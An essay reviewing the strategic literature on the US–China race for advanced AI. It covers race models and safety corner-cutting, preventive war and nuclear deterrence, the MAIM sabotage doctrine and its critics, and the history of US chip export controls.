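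These stories make the mechanism believable but don't test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases, one for each combination of gap size (small or large) and capabilities (secret or public), and someone else could have picked cases that fit less well. The number of missiles built is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone built them.

According to their paper, enmity may be high because states are already rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race, even to a friendly state, would leave the loser helpless. Either reason is enough to make a state cut corners on safety. So a government raises enmity when it tells its rival that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, whether or not the claim is true.

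### When a bigger lead backfires

In the formula, a wider lead never does harm. This result depends on the assumption that only the winner ever switches on its AI. At enmity 1, the trailing team takes no precautions, however far behind it is, but this does no harm in the model because that team loses.

A developer that loses the race can also cause a disaster, because it still runs experiments and might release a system it cannot control. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the outcome in their model, both sides took fewer precautions under high enmity, since each got less of the benefit of its own caution.

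*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning to make them safe, has implications for chip controls. It finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state leaves risky technology alone unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The risk may rise because a hostile state that expects to lose anyway has little to gain from being careful.

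So widening the lead over a bitter rival has opposite effects in two respectable models. Which model fits depends on whether the trailing state could cause a global disaster with what it has. Cutting off chips is good for safety if it leaves China unable to build anything dangerous, but it may lead to the worst outcome available if China can still build dangerous systems and is too far behind to win with careful ones.

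A leading state could also use its advantage to make the race less intense. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can sometimes enforce itself, because both sides do better by keeping it. With chip controls, the leader instead asks for restraint while offering less technology.

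### Is it rational to race at all?

The models so far assume that everyone races. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the think tank RAND, examines whether two countries would want to race. Each chooses a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to account for the added risk of catastrophe.

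Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x) × (A − B), before subtracting the cost, c. If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had held back. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does.

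For example, suppose winning is worth 100 and losing 20, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. If a race costs each country 10, both race, and each expects 50 instead of the 60 it would expect if both held back. If a race costs each country 30, neither wants to start one, but each will still join one. A country facing an accelerating rival expects 30 if it accelerates too and only 14 if it holds back, so a mistaken belief that the other side is racing is enough to cause a race.

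This last result depends on an assumption, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation, that one hasty country causes all the harm and a second adds none. A more realistic assumption is that two reckless projects are more dangerous than one. If the second added another 30 in the example, joining the race would give 0 and holding back would still give 14. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, so there would be no race.

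Much of the disagreement in this literature is about whether one country's restraint reduces the danger if the other country races anyway:

- In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), countries race however large the catastrophe is. Roughly speaking, a disaster that hits everyone, whoever causes it, doesn't affect a country's choice between going first and letting its rival go first.
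- *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it counts domination by a rival as a separate cost that need not be as bad as losing control of AI. Uncertainty about the capability needed also means that neither side can be sure of winning.
- Fudenberg and Koh (2026), whose model of two firms *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes, found that racing goes on forever when the risk is low and stops when it is high. When firms can hide their capabilities, it is harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

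In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also concludes that adding existential risks to the game could make cooperation possible. In every case, governments' choices depend on how much risk they believe there is. Two governments that think alignment is easy will race even if they are wrong, so persuading both that the danger is real can change the game even if relations between them don't improve.

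Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. When AGI is probably many rounds away and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, both countries have something to lose if cooperation breaks down, but they have less to lose as AGI gets closer. Cooperation is therefore hardest to sustain when the stakes are highest, which is a reason to start early on any agreement.

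People who say that the AI race is obviously a prisoner's dilemma are claiming to know that the prize is bigger than the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the label. On RAND's numbers, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who thinks that hurried development will probably kill everybody, but it is one for a leader who thinks the risk is negligible.

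### How rivalry weakens precautions in practice

Somebody has to work out how to make an AI system safe, but in most of these models a developer can get as much safety as it wants just by going slower. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a picture from Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe only while a developer knows how to handle systems more capable than any it has built. Racing gives researchers less time to study systems at each level of capability. It also moves people, and AI systems that could do safety research, onto making AI more powerful or fending off the rival. Many people who favour racing argue that safety research needs access to advanced AI. If they are right, this is a serious problem for their case. A developer could avoid it by using its lead to work on safety, but only if it actually slowed down.

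The clearest examples of corner-cutting come from companies. After ChatGPT succeeded, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models. In 2024 several safety researchers, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned from leading laboratories and complained that release schedules took precedence over safety. These American companies were competing with other American companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, increasing the number of equal teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83% when enmity is 1 and capabilities are public. Better relations with China would not remove the pressure from domestic competition, though worse relations could add to it.

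A government can require by law that all its companies take precautions, which stops them from undercutting one another, but it may not want to if it fears falling behind another country. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, think national standards are less workable in such conditions and that some international arrangement will be necessary. They also found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a reason to doubt that countries will coordinate on AI without a deliberate effort.

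*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) documents this mechanism. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. Abiri also cites OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". These examples are better evidence than the missile stories because they concern AI and show people using the rivalry as a reason for fewer rules. But companies have always resisted regulation, so some of these arguments would have appeared without China, and it is hard to say how many votes the rivalry changed.

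Abiri doubts that giving up safety rules would even produce a lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, according to figures he published in 2025. If leads are that short, a government gains too little from one to justify giving up the rules. The formula supports the same conclusion, since a small lead over a hostile rival leaves little room for precautions.

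Competition also has effects other than carelessness. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* examines seven effects in three groups: those that can raise the risk of war, those that can raise the risk of accidents, and those that can cause dangerous technologies to spread. Founders Pledge thinks most of these effects become more dangerous as competition intensifies, but it is very uncertain about how large they are and, for some, whether they raise or lower risk. For example, a government that hides its AI work from a rival may slow the spread of dangerous designs, but it also excludes outsiders who might have noticed a mistake.

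Founders Pledge's biggest concern is whether anything will work, because states have strong incentives to compete and people inside them have incentives to encourage competition. This should make donors cautious about any project justified only by its potential to reduce competition. One option Founders Pledge lists is research on safety culture in government bureaucracies, which could reduce accidents even if the rivalry continued.

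### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Most of the models assume a race, so they cannot show whether the United States and China are in one. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a state's best choice may be to stay out of the race, as most states did with nuclear weapons.

Some leaders in American government and industry believe there is a race to build AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 called for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that this story of a race is largely American-made. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that the strong version of the story depends on several assumptions, including that AI can speed up AI research and that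 the leader can then keep its lead indefinitely. He thinks these assumptions might become true at some point. *When the chips are down* (2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, treats people and companies in the technology industry as "power brokers" in the race. Many of them stand to gain from it through government support or lighter regulation.

Paul Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). In his account, American specialists who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI began to worry about China in particular around 2021 and 2022. The US government then tried to slow China down, and Chinese companies responded by working harder to replace American technology. Triolo adds that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military. This is weak evidence against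 a race, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also civilian companies, and few people would say they aren't racing.

A better reason for doubt, which Abraham and colleagues mention, is that China may be concentrating on getting AI into wide use while the United States concentrates on building the most advanced models. A country focused on wide use wants good AI soon but has less need to be first. In their model's terms, it thinks the gap between A and B is small, so it has less reason to accelerate.

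Other evidence suggests that people in China believe in the race too. Amadori and colleagues include Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. In March 2025 the Chinese government said it would increase its support for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek built advanced models despite the American chip controls, and Huawei is trying to rebuild the whole supply chain for AI chips inside China. Abiri, who teaches in China, finds that the logic of competition discourages regulation in both China and the United States.

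Both sides can be right because they often mean different things by "race". China is competing hard in AI, and at least one of its largest companies, Alibaba, says it wants to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues make the narrower claim that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. Alibaba's ambitions don't refute that, since a company's goal is not a national programme, and general AI funding could pay for factory robots as easily as for superintelligence. The public evidence suggests that the narrower claim is more likely true than false. But a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and Beijing could change its mind before outsiders noticed.

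If Americans wrongly assume that China isn't racing, they may lose a lead that was giving them room to be careful. If they wrongly assume that it is, they will give up precautions to beat a rival that isn't competing. Albert Einstein thought he had made the second mistake about Germany. He said after the war that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." A chip ban or a crash programme might also push China into racing when it had been content to follow. If China then concluded that it could not catch up, it might consider attacking before the American lead became permanent.

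## How a lead in AI could provoke an attack

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming much stronger. (A preemptive attack is a response to an enemy who seems about to strike.) China might consider a preventive attack if it expected an American lead in AI to become permanent, and the United States might consider one if it were about to lose its lead. Such a war would probably leave both countries worse off, so the puzzle is why they wouldn't make a deal instead.

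### Why states fight when both will lose

War is destructive, so for almost any war there is some settlement both sides would have preferred to fighting. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason he gave is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honour it later.

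Suppose two countries both want something worth 100. If they fight over it now, each has an even chance of winning and the war costs each 10, so each expects to end up with 40. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. But suppose one country will soon have a 90% chance of winning. It could then expect 80 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, which would leave the other country at most 20. The other country therefore does better by fighting now, while it can still expect 40.

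The rising country would prefer to avoid this. It could promise the other side 45 forever, keep 55, and still be 15 better off than after a war. But nobody can enforce that promise, and both countries know that the rising one will later be strong enough to get at least 80. War can therefore break out even if neither country is malicious or mistaken.

In this example, fighting now pays when

**rise in the rival's chance of winning × value of the prize > both sides' combined cost of war**

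The left side is 0.4 × 100, or 40, and the right side is 20. If the rival's chance of winning were going to rise only from 50% to 60%, the left side would be 10 and the two countries could still settle. A slow rise is safer for the same reason, since they can adjust the terms a little at a time.

Nuclear weapons increase the right side by making war more destructive. If war did 60 in damage to each country, the combined damage would exceed the value of the whole prize, and no shift in power could make an attack worthwhile. But this holds only if a country that waits risks losing nothing more than the prize. Leaders who expect a stronger rival to destroy their country might see waiting as little better than nuclear war. The example also assumes that war permanently decides who gets the prize. An attack that only delays a rival by a year is worth much less.

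Countries can also fight because they disagree about who is stronger. If each of the two countries thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. They may not be able to settle the disagreement by sharing information, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and a country that reveals how a weapon works may help the other side defend against it.

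### How AI could unsettle the balance of power

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence has three dangers for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or AI could escape human control. They think losing control could be far worse than the other two, and much of that danger comes from the carelessness that the race models describe. Their argument about war is mostly about how AI would change the balance of power.

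Governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles. Tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each expect to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers were already inside its systems.

Fearon thinks fear of hackers might make war a little less likely. He makes this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. If neither side can trust its own systems, he argues, both are less confident that a complicated military operation will work, so starting one is riskier. This applies only if the two sides are about equally vulnerable. A country that could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling its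 enemy's would have a large advantage, at least for a while.

AI could also shift the balance of power unusually fast. AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems. Rendall and colleagues say that if AI took over the rest, the result could be an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one and a single state gains a decisive advantage over its rivals. Such a jump would make the left side of the formula large.

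Military power would probably grow more slowly than the AI behind it. Fearon points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm is useless until factories have made the drones and an army has learned to fight with them, which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. This delay gives a rival time to adjust, but also time to attack. If power shifted overnight and in secret, nobody would have a chance to prevent it. The most dangerous case may be a breakthrough that everyone can see and whose military effects are still a year or two away.

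Specialists disagree about whether a quick race would be safer than a slow one. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states know little about their rivals' abilities and intentions. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger, and warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which would be hard to achieve because competing governments have good reasons to hide their work, and Rendall and colleagues expect them to become more secretive.

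Rendall and colleagues also describe how AI could turn a crisis into a war that nobody planned. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a government that is losing ground might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine for fear that an enemy's first strike would paralyse the government. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Several countries have given assurances that humans will keep control of these decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. An AI adviser could also miss things that people understand intuitively, or be deceived by an enemy, and officials overwhelmed by data might trust it anyway.

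AI might also make peace easier. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could reduce scarcity, help monitor arms control agreements and perhaps allow countries to make binding commitments. A binding commitment would solve the problem in Fearon's example, because the declining country could then trust the rising one to keep its promise of 45. But the technology would have to exist, and both countries would have to trust it, before power shifted.

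### Would anyone really attack?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would provoke an attack. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and many policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That disbelief makes them less likely to fight over AI, but also less careful about it. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be impossible. It is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing data centres in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like a harmless commercial activity.

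Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, adds in his chapter of the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that China may not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy what they can, and then try to put it to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research they hoped to exploit. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

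Rendall and colleagues still think an attack is possible. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles nearby, and they think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. But the crisis doesn't show that leaders would bomb a nuclear power, since President Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike. He also had photographs of the missiles, and it would be much harder to get such clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

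In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found that a state was more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one.

RAND later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that it uses:

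- the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well an attack would work
- what an attack would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable

The last of these can undo much of the restraint that comes from fear of a war's losses, because a leader who expects to fight sooner or later sees no way to avoid those losses by waiting and only has to decide when the odds are best. RAND finds the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's lead to last.

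The finding about monopolies suggests that the attacker could be the country in the lead, not only a desperate country that is falling behind. A country that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose and may believe that its new weapons would let it attack at little risk to itself. A government that tries to get a long lead should therefore decide in advance what it will do when the lead starts to run out. If its officials have spent years saying that the country must keep its lead, they may find it hard to let a rival catch up.

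A low probability of preventive war can still matter, because such a war could kill billions of people. But a low estimate is a reason against treating preventive war as the default result of competition in AI, and against rejecting a measure merely because one can imagine it ending in an attack.

Because so much depends on what leaders believe, warning them about AI carries its own risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes this as a trap for people in AI policy. If they explain to officials how powerful AI may become, the officials may take it seriously enough to consider an attack, but if they don't, governments will be unprepared. Clark notes that most people would choose to inform the officials, but he doesn't think this fully resolves the problem.

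Work that many effective altruists do can raise the risk of an attack, depending partly on which message officials hear. The claim that the winner of the AI race will rule the world gives rivals a reason to attack as well as to race. A warning that nobody knows how to control AI also leaves them a motive to attack, since a runaway AI could kill people in every country. But in that case the two sides need to promise each other not to build such an AI, which outsiders can at least try to check. If officials expect the winner to rule the world, the leading side has to promise to use overwhelming power kindly later, and nobody can check that.

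### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

The argument for preventive war is weaker if a country with superintelligence still couldn't defeat a nuclear power, as Fearon's chapter argues. He writes that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has far more wealth and warheads, but they have given it no noticeable power to make the Kim regime disarm.

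Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength are decisive, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such a conflict if it cares more about what is at stake. This would remain true even if economic growth from AI made its rival stronger.

To escape the auction, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence against them. Fearon considers both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically test. The target could also add decoys and make random choices that no AI could predict. If a defence made the enemy lose confidence in its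 missiles, it would look for other ways to deliver nuclear bombs. Concern about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would not give a country a large enough military advantage to justify panic, intensive arms racing or a preemptive attack. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, but regards this as fanciful.

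How convincing this argument is depends on how powerful one is willing to imagine AI becoming. Fearon objects that people can't usefully discuss policy if they can credit AI with any ability that the laws of physics permit. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. People once had no conception of viruses, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

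Rendall and colleagues are right that nobody can set a firm limit on what a mature superintelligence could do. But a preventive attack would happen before or soon after somebody built one, when submarines would still be hard to find and any new weapons would mostly exist as designs. Fearon's argument is strongest for that period, and it gives a country that is falling behind less reason to fear the leader and more reason to think it can wait.

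Leaders might not believe Fearon. Mueller stresses that their expectations about AI matter more for stability than the facts do, so fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were impossible. Governments can make their nuclear forces harder to find and destroy, which would make Fearon's conclusion both truer and easier to believe. He warns that such efforts could also lead to an arms race with dangers of its own. He thinks the most likely route to nuclear war is a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first, rather than a planned surprise attack.

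### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They called their doctrine mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The three worried that, without this threat, officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

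Hendrycks and his colleagues think the threat already exists. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Their reasoning again rests on the commitment problem. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. The doctrine is meant to let states know what will provoke sabotage and respond in small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement with better verification.

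Despite its name, MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state threatens to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. For this to keep the peace, states must be able to see their rivals' progress and know which activities will provoke those rivals. They also need sabotage that works and a way to keep it from escalating into war.

Critics challenged the doctrine soon after it appeared. They included David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and a group from RAND (Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr). Hendrycks and Khoja summarised their objections in order to answer them.

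Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if it let one country start an "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research and development that runs without people. Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that governments would have the foresight to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands prepare for such things even when the stakes are low. This is persuasive about spying and planning but less so about carrying out a major attack, because presidents have to approve one, and Rendall and colleagues expect presidents to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

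#### Seeing what a rival is doing

Rehman and his colleagues worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack a rival that was nowhere near superintelligence. Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, points out that AI progress is hard to observe and that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems are serious, but argue that they arise in any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would reduce them by encouraging transparency and inspections.

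Uncertainty about a rival's progress would exist without MAIM, but a doctrine under which states act on what they see makes mistakes more dangerous. A government that misjudges a rival's progress may waste some money, but if it also has a plan to sabotage that progress, the same misjudgement can start a conflict.

States' ability to monitor each other's AI projects also depends at present on bad security. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is so lax that well-resourced countries can get at their information. Many people who worry about AI want the companies to fix this so that nobody steals a dangerous model. Under MAIM, however, China might suspect that an American company that improved its security had something to hide. Inspections could replace spying, but only if states agreed to them.

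#### Knowing where the red lines are

A threat cannot deter people who don't know what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems build the next generation without human involvement. Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most projections, it would take months to years, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines with a wider margin.

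They also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice if the power grid went down, while AI is taking over AI research gradually and inside private companies, with no obvious point at which human researchers stop mattering. A foreign rival might think the line had been crossed long before the company did, or not notice until it was too late. An earlier and more visible limit, such as a cap on the compute in one project, would be a better trigger, although it would also catch more harmless projects.

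#### Making the threat matter

Hendrycks and Khoja think that states could sabotage today's most advanced AI projects, because these depend on huge data centres and fragile supply chains. But the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues point out that a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. For example, if its project has a one-in-five chance of surviving, trying gives it that chance of getting superintelligence, whereas giving up gives it none. Abecassis likewise argues that sabotage would not harm a determined country enough to deter it.

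The real cost may be somewhat higher, because a country that holds back keeps its data centres, which also earn money from ordinary uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja instead respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined country. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it might choose less risky research methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps".

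The delay would be valuable. The inference about intentions is more dangerous. A country might protect its data centres simply because its rivals were threatening to sabotage them, and those rivals would then take that protection as proof of aggression. This is the security dilemma. It is hard to see what "sober next steps" would be except a larger attack.

#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

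Rehman and his colleagues called threats to sabotage AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is what is coercive, and that sabotage in response would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this view as they come to understand superintelligence, just as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how norms will change, but MAIM would be most dangerous before then, because the target would see what the attacker considered self-defence as an unprovoked attack on its companies.

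Wildeford and Delaney raised the problem that the victim of a covert attack may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project regardless of who the saboteur is. That may be true of the decision to start a project. But they also want early acts of sabotage to serve as warnings, and an anonymous warning is not much use because the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for an accident. If the attacker admits responsibility, the victim's leaders will be under pressure to retaliate.

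Equal retaliation might not deter the attacker either. Rehman and his colleagues suggest that a state losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its weaker AI programme if it could destroy a stronger one. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than the loss of its AI, which could turn a dispute over data centres into a general war. Mueller thinks that nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage large attacks on the United States or China. They may fail to deter smaller or more ambiguous attacks, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is.

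In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison now reflects poorly on MAIM, because by March 2026 the United States and Iran were in open conflict, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. One case doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war, and the conflict had other causes. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it should have been easier to coerce than China or Russia.

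MAIM describes a real temptation to attack a rival's AI project, though a state that feels it would do better to start with a private warning than with missiles. MAIM is much less convincing as a reason to expect stability. Without agreed inspections, states would be threatening one another over activities they could barely see. If they had already agreed to inspections, they would have much of the cooperation that the threats were supposed to bring about.

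### Protecting AI projects or leaving them exposed

RAND and the supporters of MAIM both want to avoid a preventive war, but they give conflicting advice on data centres. RAND's paper on preventive attack recommends making data centres dispersed, hardened and redundant, so that an attack would achieve less. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI development in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because under MAIM each side's restraint depends on the other's ability to disable its projects. Mueller observes that a country can't maximise both its protection, to deter attacks, and its vulnerability, to reassure rivals.

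Protection has practical drawbacks too. A country has to pay for it in advance, it may slow AI progress, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. But many protective measures don't threaten anybody, such as spare capacity that keeps hospitals and banks running after an attack. A rival has much more to fear from a buried data centre that trains secret models. Mueller also favours better ways to trace attacks. These seem useful under either approach because they make covert sabotage riskier and false accusations less likely.

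Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy centred on resilience. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. This would make a shift in power less frightening for the United States. It does less to reduce the danger that AI will escape control, because a country that can withstand a rival's progress can still suffer from the rival's mistakes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that criticises MAIM, also favours resilience but combines it with mutual restraint and assurance.

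Assurance addresses the commitment problem most directly. If the leading country shared technology or opened its projects to inspection, its rivals might have less to fear from its lead. Mueller considers this ambitious for the United States and China at present, because reputations change slowly and each side will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. He thinks rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. The arrangement will also last only while the leading country values cooperation more than what it could take by force.

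## Restricting chip exports to China

By sharing technology with a rival, a leading country can calm the rival's fear of being left behind. Since 2022 the United States has mostly done the opposite by trying to keep China from getting the chips that advanced AI needs.

Compute, the processing power that AI runs on, is the easiest part of AI for a government to control, because chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop and very few companies can make good ones. Software and data are easily copied, and researchers publish many of their best ideas. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading models, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* lists Japan, Germany and South Korea as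 other allies important to chip-making. The United States can therefore substantially restrict China's chip supply, provided its allies cooperate.

American officials did not design the controls mainly with misaligned AI in mind. As national security adviser, Jake Sullivan said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities" (quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as half of a strategy to reach AGI first; the other half is building up compute at home and with partners. People who support the controls for safety reasons are relying on a policy that others designed to beat rivals, and Chinese leaders will probably judge the policy by what its designers say.

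### The October 2022 rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, released the rules on 7 October 2022. A week later Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, summarised an analysis of them by Gregory Allen of CSIS. The rules acted at four stages of production, and each stage blocked a way around the one before:

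1. Chips. American companies could no longer sell China any chip above a certain level of performance. Washington had previously banned such sales only to the Chinese military, which Allen thought had failed because China deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian organisations.
2. Design software. Engineers need specialised programs to design an advanced chip. Without them, Chinese companies would struggle to design replacements for the chips they could no longer buy.
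3. Chip-making equipment. Chinese companies might still manage with older design programs, so the rules also barred the sale of advanced manufacturing machines. American citizens could no longer help to repair or maintain such machines in China, and some stopped work at once for fear of breaking the law.
4. Components of that equipment. China could try to build its own machines, so the rules covered critical parts for them too. Allen thought China would be "starting from scratch" in an industry with seven decades of accumulated experience.

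The rules also bound foreign companies that use American technology, including nearly all makers of advanced chips. A commenter on Clare's post cited a language model that Chinese researchers had trained entirely on Huawei chips as a sign that China had alternatives. Another, Wei Dai, pointed out that TSMC had made those chips and would no longer be allowed to.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

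Nvidia responded by redesigning its chips to fall just under the limits. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 of these modified chips, so its success is weaker evidence against the controls than many people thought. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes how the government extended the controls to these chips in October 2023 and expanded the rules again in December 2024. By then Nvidia had designed another weaker chip for China, the H20.

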